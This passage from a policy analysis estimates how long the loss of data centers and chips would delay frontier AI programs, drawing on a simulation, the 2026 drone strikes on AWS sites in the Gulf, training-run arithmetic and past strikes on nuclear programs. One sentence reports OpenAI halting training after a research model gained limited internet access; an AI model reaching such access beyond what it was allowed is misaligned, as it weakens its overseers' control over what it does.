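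A government that had already centralized its chips would gain less by centralizing after a loss. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, predicts that China will concentrate its chips in very large clusters even without such a loss, so that at least one Chinese lab can nearly match American labs in training frontier models. If it does, its baseline will already include the benefit of centralizing, and the program will have little else to fall back on after a loss. The United States, where several companies own large stocks of chips, would have more to redistribute.

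The simulation also treats the transfer as instant and free. In practice, engineers would have to move work between different chips and software, and companies would lose customers whose payments help fund new data centers. The simulated offset is therefore probably close to the most that centralization could achieve.

### Where "one to five years" applies

The author offers one to five years as a rough guide, but several of the simulation's results fall outside that range. A single loss of installed compute, with supply intact, causes a delay of less than a year. The chips-only calculation gives a delay of two to five months for a 90% loss, and centralization could reduce that to zero.

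The 7.5-year figure lies above the range. It requires both an early loss of capacity and a long fall in the supply of new chips. A single loss could not produce it, because new capacity would replace what was lost long before then.

For losses in the last year before superintelligence, no scenario in the simulation gives more than three years, however much compute disappears. The author's six-month figure belongs at this late end, and it happens to equal the threshold that Delaney uses in estimating whether attacks would matter. (Delaney also mentored the simulation project, so the two are not fully independent.)

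The range therefore applies to large losses that include future supply and occur neither very early nor very late. An analyst who applied it to a fire that destroyed half of one country's chips would estimate a delay several times too long.

### Which way the assumptions push the answer

The simulation assumes that the government will pay whatever it costs to keep construction on its original schedule. Its author concedes that private investors and insurers would probably be scared off, since few of them want to finance a billion-dollar building that a rival has reason to destroy. If nobody replaces their money, fewer chips are added and the initial loss is diluted more slowly. If the country loses half its chips and investors then fund only half of the planned additions, a milestone 36 months away slips by almost nine months instead of one. Assuming full government funding and steady private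 investment therefore makes the simulated delays too short.

Chip production became a binding limit on AI construction in 2026, according to CNAS (2026), and new manufacturing capacity takes years to build. A government could therefore hardly beat the planned schedule by spending more, except by taking chips meant for other buyers. This doesn't undermine the washout, which needs only the chips already planned and never replaces the lost ones.

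The simulation could also overestimate compute growth, which would make its delays from one-time losses too short. Epoch AI's *compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that growth will slow because each new scale-up requires larger data centers and more chip factories, which take longer to build. If the doubling time rose from nine months to eighteen, every delay in the washout table would double, and a stock of four times the original size would arrive three months late instead of six weeks.

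The author also extrapolates how chips are distributed, assuming that they will keep concentrating in a few very large clusters. The simulation reports delays for a given percentage of compute lost, so this assumption matters when converting physical damage into that percentage. If developers spread their chips over more places, the same damage would destroy a smaller share, and anyone relying on the extrapolation would overstate the delay. A wrong estimate of the leading developer's share would also affect the estimated gain from centralization, because a leader that already owned half the country's compute would gain much less than the simulated leader, which owns a quarter.

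The simulation's results depend most on the assumption that software progress accelerates. If AI research speeds itself up as the simulation assumes, better algorithms make up for missing chips within a few years, and no loss can delay the program for long. If it doesn't, the program needs many more chips to reach the same milestone, and a lasting shortage causes a longer delay. The shortage would also cause a longer delay in Whitfill and colleagues' model, in which capability grows in step with compute. The simulation's upper limit of about three years on the delay from late losses would not hold without the acceleration.

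Estimates of when the acceleration will start have also changed. In its early 2026 update, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work. Under the newer forecast, a loss on any given date would hit a program more than a year closer to superintelligence. The delay would be shorter than under the older forecast if the loss includes future supply, but longer if it is a single loss with supply intact, because the program has less time to replace its chips before the milestone.

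## How quickly damaged capacity is repaired, replaced or reallocated

The simulation assumes a schedule for replacing lost chips with new ones, and the delays it estimates depend on that schedule. An operator that loses a data center can repair it, build or rent a substitute, or move the work to machines it still has. Repairs and construction take months or years, but moving work can take a single night, so a program's delay depends heavily on how much work it can move and what it gives up to make room.

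### The Gulf data centers since March 2026

The clearest wartime case involves Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider. In early March 2026, a few days after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran, Iranian drones struck two AWS data centers in the United Arab Emirates. Fortune (2026) reported that a third, in Bahrain, was damaged when a drone landed nearby. AWS described structural damage, power loss and water damage from firefighting. Tom's Hardware reports that drones and missiles hit the company's sites in the two countries several times during the war.

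On April 30, about eight weeks after the first strikes, AWS said that restoring its UAE operations would take several months. It had suspended billing and still listed 37 services there as disrupted, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). Some customers' systems kept working, but AWS urged all customers to move what they could to other regions and restore the rest from backups.

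In its next major update, on September 15, AWS said that it now could not recover data or resources that existed only in Bahrain, or only in one of the three UAE availability zones. These zones are separate groups of data centers within a region, so a customer with copies in several zones can survive the failure of one. The damage in Bahrain reached several zones at once and exceeded what AWS designs its services to withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). Work continued on the other two UAE zones, according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026). AWS also said it was replacing the affected infrastructure and would give an update on restoring service "in the coming months", according to Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*.

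The worst-hit sites were still out of service after six and a half months, and the plan for them had changed from repair to replacement. This gives a minimum recovery time but no maximum. As Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out, the war also disrupted ports and may have made it harder to attract engineers and construction managers. The case therefore doesn't show how long the same repairs would take in peacetime, but the wartime figure is arguably more useful for estimating the effects of an attack.

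AWS's customers recovered much faster than its buildings. AWS said most of them had resumed operations in other regions, and Careem, a Dubai company, did so overnight, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage*. The damage had little apparent effect on AWS's total sales, which rose 39.3% to $46 billion in the quarter that ended on September 30, the fastest growth in nearly five years, according to D'Innocenzio (2026) in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*.

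This evidence is hard to apply to frontier AI. The Gulf sites served cloud customers, whose websites and databases mostly run on modest numbers of ordinary servers that any region can supply. A frontier training run needs tens of thousands of AI chips with fast connections between them, and far fewer sites can host one. The sales figures also suggest that the damaged sites were a small part of AWS's capacity, so the case provides almost no evidence about the effects of losing half of it.

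Permanent data loss matters for an AI lab, which has code, records of experiments and the saved state of runs in progress as well as the weights of finished models. If the lab keeps copies elsewhere, it loses only the work done since the last copy. Without them, a training run that was 30 days old when the building failed has to start over.

### Building a replacement

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated, for ten countries, how long a large operator takes to get from project approval to running chips. Their figures are roughly medians drawn from completed and announced projects, and exclude early land planning and permitting.

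| Country | Months from approval to first operation |
|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates (before any war delays) | 22 |
| United States | 24 |
| United Kingdom | 34 |
| South Korea | 40 |
| Germany | 42 |

Data center build times vary widely. OpenAI switched on the first phase of a data center in Texas, with 147 megawatts of power, in thirteen months. Colt opened a smaller one in Mumbai six years after buying the land.

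Rebuilding on a damaged site may be faster than starting on a new one, because the land, the permits and perhaps the grid connection are already in place. This would help most where the grid causes the delay. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put grid connection times at roughly three years in Scotland and up to five or more in the rest of the United Kingdom. A UK operator whose connection survived could save years, while one in Texas might save much less. Nobody has tested this on a destroyed AI data center, and the Gulf sites are not yet back in service.

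War also makes construction slower and more expensive. To test their financial model, Phillips-Robins and colleagues assumed that the conflict would delay UAE construction by six months in one scenario and a year in another. They also cite one estimate that the price of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold, to $5 million for $100 million of coverage. Pure Data Centre Group paused its planned investments in the Middle East, according to Tech Newsday. Both facts make it more plausible that private investors would not pay to rebuild after an attack, although the simulation assumes they would.

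But in July, four months after the drones hit its buildings, Amazon raised its worldwide capital spending plan for 2026 from $200 billion to $220 billion. Investors seem to have become wary of the region, not of data centers in general. They might react differently to an attack on the country where most of the industry's data centers are.

The size of the loss also matters, apart from the share of a program's compute it represents. Epoch AI estimated how long a lab must wait for more compute at different scales of investment:

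| What the lab has to do | Investment in compute | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About zero |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Substantially upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

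Epoch AI sums this up as about one extra year for every tenfold increase in compute. It is less sure of the number than of the direction, and elsewhere in the same essay it treats eight months as the main estimate and four as plausible. A company with enough money and urgency can finish much faster than is typical. For example, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, completed its first Colossus data center, with more than 100,000 H100 chips, in 122 days.

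Two programs that each lose half their compute can recover at very different speeds. A small lab that loses $20 million worth can rent a replacement within days, but a frontier lab that loses $15 billion worth is unlikely to find that much to rent at short notice, and a new building on that scale takes two to three years.

### Capacity already on its way

A frontier lab in this position wouldn't start from an empty field, because it would already have other buildings under construction and chips on order. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which means it doubles about every nine months. If sales had always grown at that rate, the latest quarter would account for about a fifth of all the AI computing power ever sold. A country that lost a fifth of its chips and kept buying its usual share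 would receive as much new computing power as it had lost in less than three months. (As the washout calculation showed, it would still be behind its baseline.)

A single company can install chips at a similar pace. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October that the company was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds, D'Innocenzio reports. That is roughly 6,200 chips a day, or 100,000 in 16 days.

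A damaged lab would have trouble getting replacement chips because compute is scarce. Jassy said that customers were "gobbling it up", and Justin Copie, who runs a company that sells AWS services, told Haranas that people don't realize how scarce it is. The lab would have to outbid customers who already have contracts. One lab with rich backers could probably do that, but if an attack damaged many labs' data centers at once, the labs would all be bidding for the same chips.

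New chips also need powered buildings. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that chips usually arrive at the end of construction, so an operator that has lost its building but has chips on order may have to store them in a warehouse. The delay then depends on how long the building takes, so the table of construction times is a better guide than the sales figures.

### How long a training run occupies a site

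Whether a lab can continue training its next model depends on how much computation the run needs compared with the capacity of the surviving machines. Labs usually keep the size of their training runs secret, but in December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and attributed this to better algorithms. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that these include models that set new performance records. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish added that some of the models took considerably less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. The forum user backslashN notes in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that the figure covers the later stages of training as well as the first.

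Epoch AI's rounded figures make it possible to convert this into time. An H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations per second, and a training run gets about 30% of that in practice. One chip therefore completes about 2.6 × 10^19 operations a day, and a run of 10^26 operations needs about 3.9 million chip-days:

days = 3.9 million ÷ number of chips

In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" does not rule out Anthropic's largest models having used more. Nesov supposes 3 × 10^26 operations for the biggest model of early 2026 and guesses about 1.5 × 10^27 for a successor planned for 2027. The table includes both figures and counts chips in H100-equivalents.

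| Chips on the run | 10^26 operations | 3 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 154 days | 463 days | over 6 years |
| 100,000 | 39 days | 116 days | 579 days |
| 500,000 | 8 days | 23 days | 116 days |
| 1,000,000 | 4 days | 12 days | 58 days |

A site with 100,000 chips can train a typical 2026 Claude model in under six weeks, and a site with half a million chips needs about a week. In practice, labs often run longer on fewer chips. Nesov guesses that Anthropic trained some of its 2025 and 2026 models on the equivalent of about 25,000 H100s, where a run would take five months. A lab with the equivalent of a million H100s has 365 million chip-days a year, and one run of 10^26 operations uses about 1% of that.

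Losing even a very large site would therefore not necessarily stop the next model. If the lab loses half of its million chips, it can still use 100,000 of the remaining chips for the training run and finish in 39 days, the same time as without the damage. It then has 400,000 chips for everything else instead of 900,000, a cut of 56%.

The argument is weaker for labs that would not have enough chips left at a single site. A lab whose remaining chips sit in groups of 25,000 would need five months for the same run, unless it could train across several sites at once. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家, so its competitors' runs may be larger. For the 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP run that Nesov expects, 100,000 chips would take a year and seven months, which is too slow for a race measured in months. Labs that plan runs of that size depend much more on their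 biggest sites.

### What a lab gives up

If a lab protects its training run, it has to cut compute for experiments, AI research agents and customers, and where it cuts affects when the delay appears. A model already in training might arrive on time, while the next one arrives late because its design depends on experiments that the lab no longer has the compute to run. An analyst who looked only at the first release after an attack could wrongly conclude that the damage had no effect. McCandlish makes the related point that Anthropic's low training totals don't make compute unimportant, because it remains an essential input to research.

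How far a lab can shield its research from damage depends on how much compute it was using for other things. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that labs voluntarily slow down by moving compute away from research that makes models more capable, and that they publish how they divide their compute so others can check. It illustrates this with two hypothetical labs, which spend 66% and 20% of their compute on such research. A damaged lab would move compute in the opposite direction, so the first lab could lose up to 34% of its compute before it had to cut this research, and the second up to 80%.

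If each lab loses half its capacity, the second lab's research need not slow. The first lab has only 50 of its 100 units left, so its research falls from 66 units to 50 even if it stops everything else. With the illustrative parameters from the section on growth models, this drop slows its progress by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 if it cut research in proportion to its lost capacity.

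Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation among three things the company has begun to measure and publish. If other labs did the same, an analyst could calculate each lab's slack instead of assuming it.

A lab that moves compute from customers to research loses revenue. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt AI data center earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. Moving 500 megawatts for six months would therefore cost a lab close to $6 billion, minus whatever it recovered by raising prices for its remaining customers. Because that income helps pay for new chips, the lab could protect its research this year but have fewer chips than planned two years later.

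Moving the work to other data centers also takes time. Careem could change regions overnight because it was moving ordinary services between data centers that run the same software. Training code tuned for one company's chips may need weeks of adjustment for another's, and that work would take engineers away from improving the next model.

### Why a twelve-day stop need not cost twelve days

OpenAI paused work on its best models twice in 2026 without losing any hardware. On August 18, it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, according to Axios. From September 20 to October 1, it halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access, as it reported in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

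We can't tell from these stops how much progress OpenAI lost, since nobody outside the company knows when its models would otherwise have been ready. They do make it easier to see what kind of loss a short interruption causes. Suppose the lab pauses the earlier run of 10^26 operations on 100,000 chips, due to finish on day 39, for twelve days starting on day 10. It can use the idle chips for experiments. When training resumes on day 22, the lab can still finish on day 39 by using about 172,000 chips for the last 17 days. The additional chips come from experiments, which received an equal amount of extra compute during the pause, so the lab does the same work in a different order.

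A lab can make up time lost to a pause by running other experiments during it and giving the delayed run more chips afterward, but only if those experiments were worth doing early and the run can use the extra chips without wasting many of them. If researchers need the results of a paused evaluation before they can decide what to train next, the work that depends on that decision also has to wait. A twelve-day pause can then delay the program by up to twelve days, or longer if the lab needs time to restart its systems or adds safety checks that slow every later run. A pause limited to the most capable models sets the lab back more if those models also do much of its research.

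A twelve-day outage from a power failure or minor damage is slightly worse than a pause, because the chips sit idle. A site with 100,000 chips would lose 1.2 million chip-days. For a lab with a million chips, that is 1.2 days of its total compute, and a growing lab would make it up faster later, when it has more chips. If the chips are permanently lost, the lab loses another 100,000 chip-days every day until it replaces them. The worst-hit Gulf sites had been out of service for six and a half months by mid-September. If the lab lost its 100,000-chip site for that long, it would lose about 20 million chip-days, enough for five training runs of 10^26 operations.

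## What attacks on nuclear programs show about estimates of delay

Nobody has yet destroyed a large share of a frontier lab's chips, so analysts have no AI case where they can compare a predicted delay with a real one. Nuclear weapons programs are the closest substitute. States have attacked them since 1942, officials have announced how much time the attacks gained, and inspectors and former weapons scientists have later provided evidence to check some of those claims.

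The two main jobs of a nuclear weapons program are obtaining material for a bomb and turning it into a working weapon (weaponization). The material is either plutonium from a reactor or highly enriched uranium, which usually comes from centrifuges that raise the share of the isotope uranium-235.

### Osirak and the program that followed

On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed a French-supplied research reactor at Osirak in Iraq before it began operating. The raid became the standard example of a successful strike. In 2002 Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, estimated that it had delayed Iraq's nuclear program by as much as 15 years. Kenneth Pollack, a former US National Security Council official, argued more modestly that the raid kept Iraq from having a bomb before the 1991 Gulf War, and that postwar sanctions and inspections kept it from getting one afterward.

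Reiter collects and disputes these claims in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*. A 15-year delay makes sense only if the reactor would otherwise have supplied a bomb fairly soon, and estimates of how much plutonium it could make differed enormously. The last column of the table divides 5 kilograms, roughly what the most sophisticated bomb design needs, by each estimate.

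| Source of the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraqi scientists, 1979 | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| French | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israeli | 8 kg | 7.5 months |
| Jeremy Tamsett, a defender of the raid | 25 kg | 2.4 months |

Reiter doubts that Iraq could have diverted even the smallest of these amounts. French technicians worked at the reactor continuously, and taking enough plutonium for one bomb would have required moving highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. It would also have used extra fuel, which France supplied and could cut off.

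Iraq's response to the raid matters as much as the loss of the reactor. Reiter reports that the nuclear program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. The Modern War Institute at West Point describes a smaller, tenfold increase. Saddam Hussein released a leading physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from detention and eventually put him in charge. Iraq also switched from plutonium to secretly enriching uranium.

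*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) used new Iraqi sources and found that the raid triggered a covert weapons program that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. It found that Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability ten years later, despite gross inefficiencies. According to The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*, Braut-Hegghammer found that political support for a weapon had been "inconsistent at best" before the raid.

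Reiter differs on that last point, writing that Saddam ordered scientists to build a weapon as early as December 1979. His source is the memoir of Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi physicist. Several people accuse Hamza of exaggeration, including David Albright, a former weapons inspector who once wrote an article with him. Braut-Hegghammer's account is probably safer to rely on.

Tamsett draws the opposite conclusion from the same history. Iraq had no bomb in 1991, and Tamsett attributes this to the raid, because enriching uranium raised supply and engineering problems that plutonium would have avoided. In 1990 Jafar expected the centrifuges to be ready in 1993 or 1994, when Iraq would have had enough uranium for one bomb. Albright estimates it would have had enough for two by 1995. By these estimates, without the Gulf War, Iraq would have had the material for a bomb 12 to 14 years after the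 raid.

The other date needed is when Iraq would have had enough material for a bomb without the raid. If the reactor made 25 kilograms of plutonium a year and nobody interfered, that date falls in the early 1980s, and the raid delayed Iraq by about a decade. If inspectors and the French would have stopped any diversion, the reactor would never have supplied a bomb, and the raid may have hastened Iraq's bomb by leading Iraq to start its secret program sooner. The two sides agree on most of what Iraq did after 1981 but disagree about whether the raid delayed the bomb or hastened it.

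### Stuxnet and the inspectors' figures

Stuxnet, a computer worm probably made by the United States and Israel, sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant and became public in 2010. Early coverage treated it as a major setback. World Politics Review's *Stuxnet and Cyberpower in War* cites a January 2011 New York Times report that the worm had significantly disrupted and delayed Iran's nuclear efforts.

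The best-known measure of the damage is the number of centrifuges the worm made unusable, which was nearly 1,000 of 9,000 according to *A Fierce Domain*, a history of cyber conflict. If all the centrifuges were equally productive and Iran took six months to replace the broken ones, the plant would have lost a ninth of its output over those six months, or about 20 days of production.

Enrichment records don't show a collapse either. Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013, according to the Cato Institute, which quotes the political scientist Jon Lindsay's judgment that the Stuxnet worm caused "only a temporary slow-down" in enrichment. *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (Barzashka, 2013), which used data from the UN's International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), calls the evidence of the worm's impact "circumstantial and inconclusive". Physics Today's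 *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran’s nuclear program* (2013) reports that Barzashka's analysis also showed that Iran had more centrifuges and enriched to higher levels after the worm was discovered.

Two totals of Iran's enriched uranium, five years apart, are better at ruling out a long stoppage than a short one. The stock grew by an average of 58% a year. If Stuxnet had stopped all enrichment for two years, the stock would have had to more than double in each of the other three, which seems unlikely. A six-month stoppage is much harder to exclude, because we can't observe how large the stock would have been without it. Six more months of growth at the average rate would have brought it to about 10,400 kilograms by 2013.

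In Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran’s nuclear program?*, Barzashka concedes that growth might have been faster without the worm but insists that "there was no setback during that period". That is true if a setback means falling below an earlier level, but slower growth is also a delay compared with what would have happened without the worm. The records are strong evidence against a delay of years but only weak evidence against a delay of months.

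Barzashka thinks that Stuxnet helped Iran on balance, because it made the Iranians more careful about protecting their facilities, and because other governments believed that the program had suffered badly and left it "to progress quietly". An exaggerated estimate of delay can therefore do harm if it leads the attacker to relax.

### June 2025: from a few months to many years

In June 2025 Israel bombed Iran's nuclear facilities during a 12-day campaign that the United States joined. Donald Trump announced that the strikes had obliterated the program. Price, Jalonick and colleagues (2025) soon reported that an early assessment by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency put the setback at only a few months. The Algemeiner's *Iranian Nuclear Program Degraded by Up to Two Years, Pentagon Says* (2025) reports that on July 2 the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, estimated one to two years,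 "probably closer to two years", without giving evidence. Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program* lists several other official estimates.

| Who gave the estimate | Estimate | What it described |
|---|---|---|
| DIA, early assessment | A few months | The nuclear program in general |
| Rafael Grossi, head of the IAEA | "Matter of months" | Time until Iran could enrich uranium again |
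| Pentagon | One to two years | The nuclear program in general |
| Tulsi Gabbard, US intelligence director | "Years" | Time to rebuild three bombed sites |
| Israel Atomic Energy Commission | "Many years" | Iran's ability to build nuclear weapons |

Grossi's and Gabbard's estimates are compatible, because Iran might need months to get some centrifuges running and years to rebuild three industrial complexes. Neither is an estimate of when Iran could have a bomb.

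The Pentagon's figure is ambiguous because news reports differ on what it measures. Al-Monitor (2025) reported it as a delay of close to two years to uranium enrichment. Flaherty and Luna (2025), in *Iran's nuclear program knocked back 'closer to 2 years,' Pentagon says*, reported it as the time remaining, about two years, before Iran could build a weapon.

Figures that emerged in 2026 illustrate the difference. Before the June strikes, US intelligence agencies thought Iran could produce bomb-grade uranium and build a weapon in three to six months. Afterward they thought it would take nine months to a year, according to Ynet's *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year*, a Reuters story based on anonymous sources. If both ends of the range moved together, the strikes delayed Iran by about six months. Pairing opposite ends gives a delay of between three months (nine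 minus six) and nine months (twelve minus three). If a weapon had instead been two years away after the strikes, the delay would have been 18 to 21 months.

The best available estimate is much closer to the DIA's early assessment than to the Pentagon's, but it measures only how long Iran would need to build a bomb after deciding to do so. US agencies and the IAEA believe that Iran stopped developing warheads in 2003, and Iran denies wanting any. Until Iran decides to build a bomb, there is no completion date to compare with a forecast, and the six months remain hypothetical.

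### What the evidence since then has settled

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again from February 28, 2026, and agreed to a truce on April 7. The same Ynet story reports that the US estimate of nine months to a year had not changed two months after the war began. American strikes had concentrated on conventional forces, and the previous summer's bombing had left few important nuclear targets that were easy and safe to destroy.

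Much of the uncertainty concerns a stock of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. The IAEA believes about half of it was in tunnels at Isfahan but cannot check. Ynet's *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026) reported in June that the agency had no information on the stock. In October Iran was still refusing access to the damaged sites, according to International Business Times' *UN Nuclear Watchdog Referred Iran's File to Security Council* (2026). Iran also says it will not send the uranium abroad under any deal with Washington, as RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reported in November.

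Nobody outside Iran knows exactly how much enrichment capacity it had before the June 2025 strikes, which destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Iran had declared another plant at Isfahan on June 12, and inspectors planned to visit it on June 13, but the bombing began that day. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). By preventing the inspection, the attack left the attackers without some of the information they needed to estimate its effect.

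There is also a case for a longer delay. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank that Albright runs, concluded in May 2026 that the strikes had badly disrupted weaponization (Vilches Arguello 2026, *US, Israel Cripple Iran's Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows*). The strikes had also killed people central to the program. Albright told Reuters that knowledge "can't be bombed, but know-how certainly can be destroyed". If he is right, the US estimate of time to a bomb is too short, because it leaves out how hard it would be for a new team to build a working weapon.

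Researchers at Georgia Tech who assembled a dataset of attacks on nuclear scientists are more doubtful. They find that killing scientists may delay a program but is unlikely to end it, and may strengthen a state's desire for the bomb. Ellie Geranmayeh of the European Council on Foreign Relations thinks that Iran's capability is "largely still there", according to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026). The evidence so far doesn't settle how much the loss of the scientists matters, because only an attempt to build a weapon would reveal it.

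### The slowest remaining step

The delay from an attack depends on the slowest work that remains, though estimates often start from destroyed equipment because satellites can photograph it. Suppose a program needs 12 more months to produce its material and 36 to design its weapon, and does both at once. If an attack adds 18 months to the production of material, that work now takes 30 months, but the bomb is still finished in month 36, so the attack causes no delay. If the weapon design needed only 6 months, the same attack would delay the bomb by 18 months.

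Reiter thinks Iraq would have had no bomb by 1991 even if Israel had not destroyed the Osirak reactor. By then, Iraqi scientists had still not solved several weapon design problems that they would have faced with plutonium as well as with uranium.

Iran's surviving stock of uranium enriched to 60% reduced the delay from destroying its enrichment plants. Arms Control Association's *Iran’s Nuclear Program After the Strikes* describes as close to zero the time Iran needed before the strikes to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb. A crude device would then have taken months more, and a missile warhead a year or longer. Most of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade is already done at 60%, so a country that can recover such a stock needs far fewer centrifuges than one starting from ore. An analyst who counts wrecked centrifuges and assumes Iran must start from ore will overestimate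 the delay.

A count of destroyed chips can mislead in the same way if a lab's slowest step is getting a new building ready.

### When the damaged side works harder

Most estimates assume that a program continues at its old pace after an attack. Iraq shows how wrong that assumption can be. Suppose a program has ten years of work left and an attack adds five more years of work. At the old pace, the delay is five years. At one and a half times that pace, there is no delay. At three times that pace, the program finishes in five years, five years earlier than it would have without the attack.

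Extra money doesn't speed up a program in proportion. Reiter's figures imply that Iraq increased its spending 25-fold, yet Braut-Hegghammer describes the program as still grossly inefficient. But a program whose pace was slack before the attack needs to speed up only modestly to make up a delay.

Not every state responds as Iraq did. In *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a Belfer Center policy brief, Braut-Hegghammer proposes that a state's response depends on how advanced its program is. A state that has barely begun may find rebuilding too expensive and foreign suppliers unwilling to help. A state that has mastered the technology can rebuild faster, and its elites have already invested a lot in the program. An attack might push such a state to build a bomb it had not yet decided to build. Braut-Hegghammer presents this as a plausible hypothesis and warns that a state's security situation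 also shapes its choice. CSIS's *Damage to Iran’s Nuclear Program* similarly treats rebuilding in Iran as a political decision.

### Who wants which number

Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had staked their reputations on the June 2025 strikes, and their claims were among the most optimistic. Just Security reports that Hegseth cited American, Israeli and international assessments to argue that the strikes had set Iran back years, while General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, left the damage assessment to the intelligence agencies. The Defense Intelligence Agency's estimate of a short delay became public only through a leak.

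This doesn't prove that anyone altered an estimate under pressure, and the DIA's figure was preliminary. But a government that has just risked an attack has an obvious interest in a long estimate of the delay, and the damaged state may want the world to believe one too. Reiter describes how Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm the destruction of Osirak while the new program grew where they couldn't see it. Analysts should therefore be wary when the attacker and the target both seem content with the same long estimate.

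### Sixteen attacks, but only two in peacetime

A few famous cases may not be typical. Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011), in *Attacking the Atom*, examined 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. They found that the peacetime attacks delayed the target's program, but the effect was "rather modest". Wartime attacks worked less well because attackers often missed their targets or did not know where the important ones were. The attacks that gained time came well before the target was close to a bomb.

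The sample is small, especially for peacetime attacks. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) counts only two peacetime strikes since 1941, Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria. The peacetime finding therefore rests on two cases, and scholars disagree about whether the raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor caused any delay.

Fuhrmann and Kreps's statistical study, *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, tested what leads states to attack nuclear programs, not how long attacks delay them. It used every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state struck or seriously considered striking another's nuclear facilities. States were more likely to attack when they expected the other side to use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively. This makes it hard to measure delay by comparing attacked programs with the rest. Attacked states are often in bitter conflicts and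 have stronger reasons than most to want a bomb, so if they later work harder on one, the attack may be only part of the cause.

Fuhrmann and Kreps also explained in 2012 why strikes on Iran would probably achieve less than the raids on Iraq and Syria. Iraq and Syria had concentrated their facilities and relied on foreign help, and France refused to keep helping Iraq after the raid. Iran had spread its facilities out, might have secret ones, and had enough trained people to rebuild. The missing enrichment plant at Isfahan fits their warning. A frontier AI program in the United States or China resembles Iran's program in most of these ways, so Osirak is probably the wrong model for it, even if the raid succeeded.

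### Where the comparison with AI fails

Ignoring what survives an attack is a bigger mistake when estimating delay for an AI program than for a nuclear one, because a lab can back up its model's weights. Bombing could bury Iran's uranium or make it hard to reach, and Iran cannot duplicate it, whereas a backed-up model survives in full.

Nuclear programs also need a minimum amount of highly enriched uranium or plutonium. A state with less than that cannot build a bomb, however good its scientists are, and inspectors can express its potential in kilograms. AI has no equivalent, because losing compute slows research without stopping it, and nobody can name the number of chips below which a program fails. An estimate of delay to an AI program therefore has to be based on the rate of progress over time, which makes it more sensitive to assumptions about the pace of research.

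Analysts can measure delay to a nuclear program against a fixed milestone, the first weapon. A bomb built to a 1940s design still works, so a state that gets one five years late gets roughly what it wanted. For AI, analysts have to choose a milestone, and its value to the damaged side depends on what rivals have built in the meantime, because a model that arrives two years late may be far behind the frontier.

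A surge like Iraq's would also be harder to repeat. Iraq's program was small in 1981, so the government could multiply its budget many times. The largest American technology companies already spend about 2% of US GDP on compute, so a 25-fold increase would take half of the economy. To expand its effort, a damaged AI program would mostly have to redirect existing resources, such as other companies' surviving chips.

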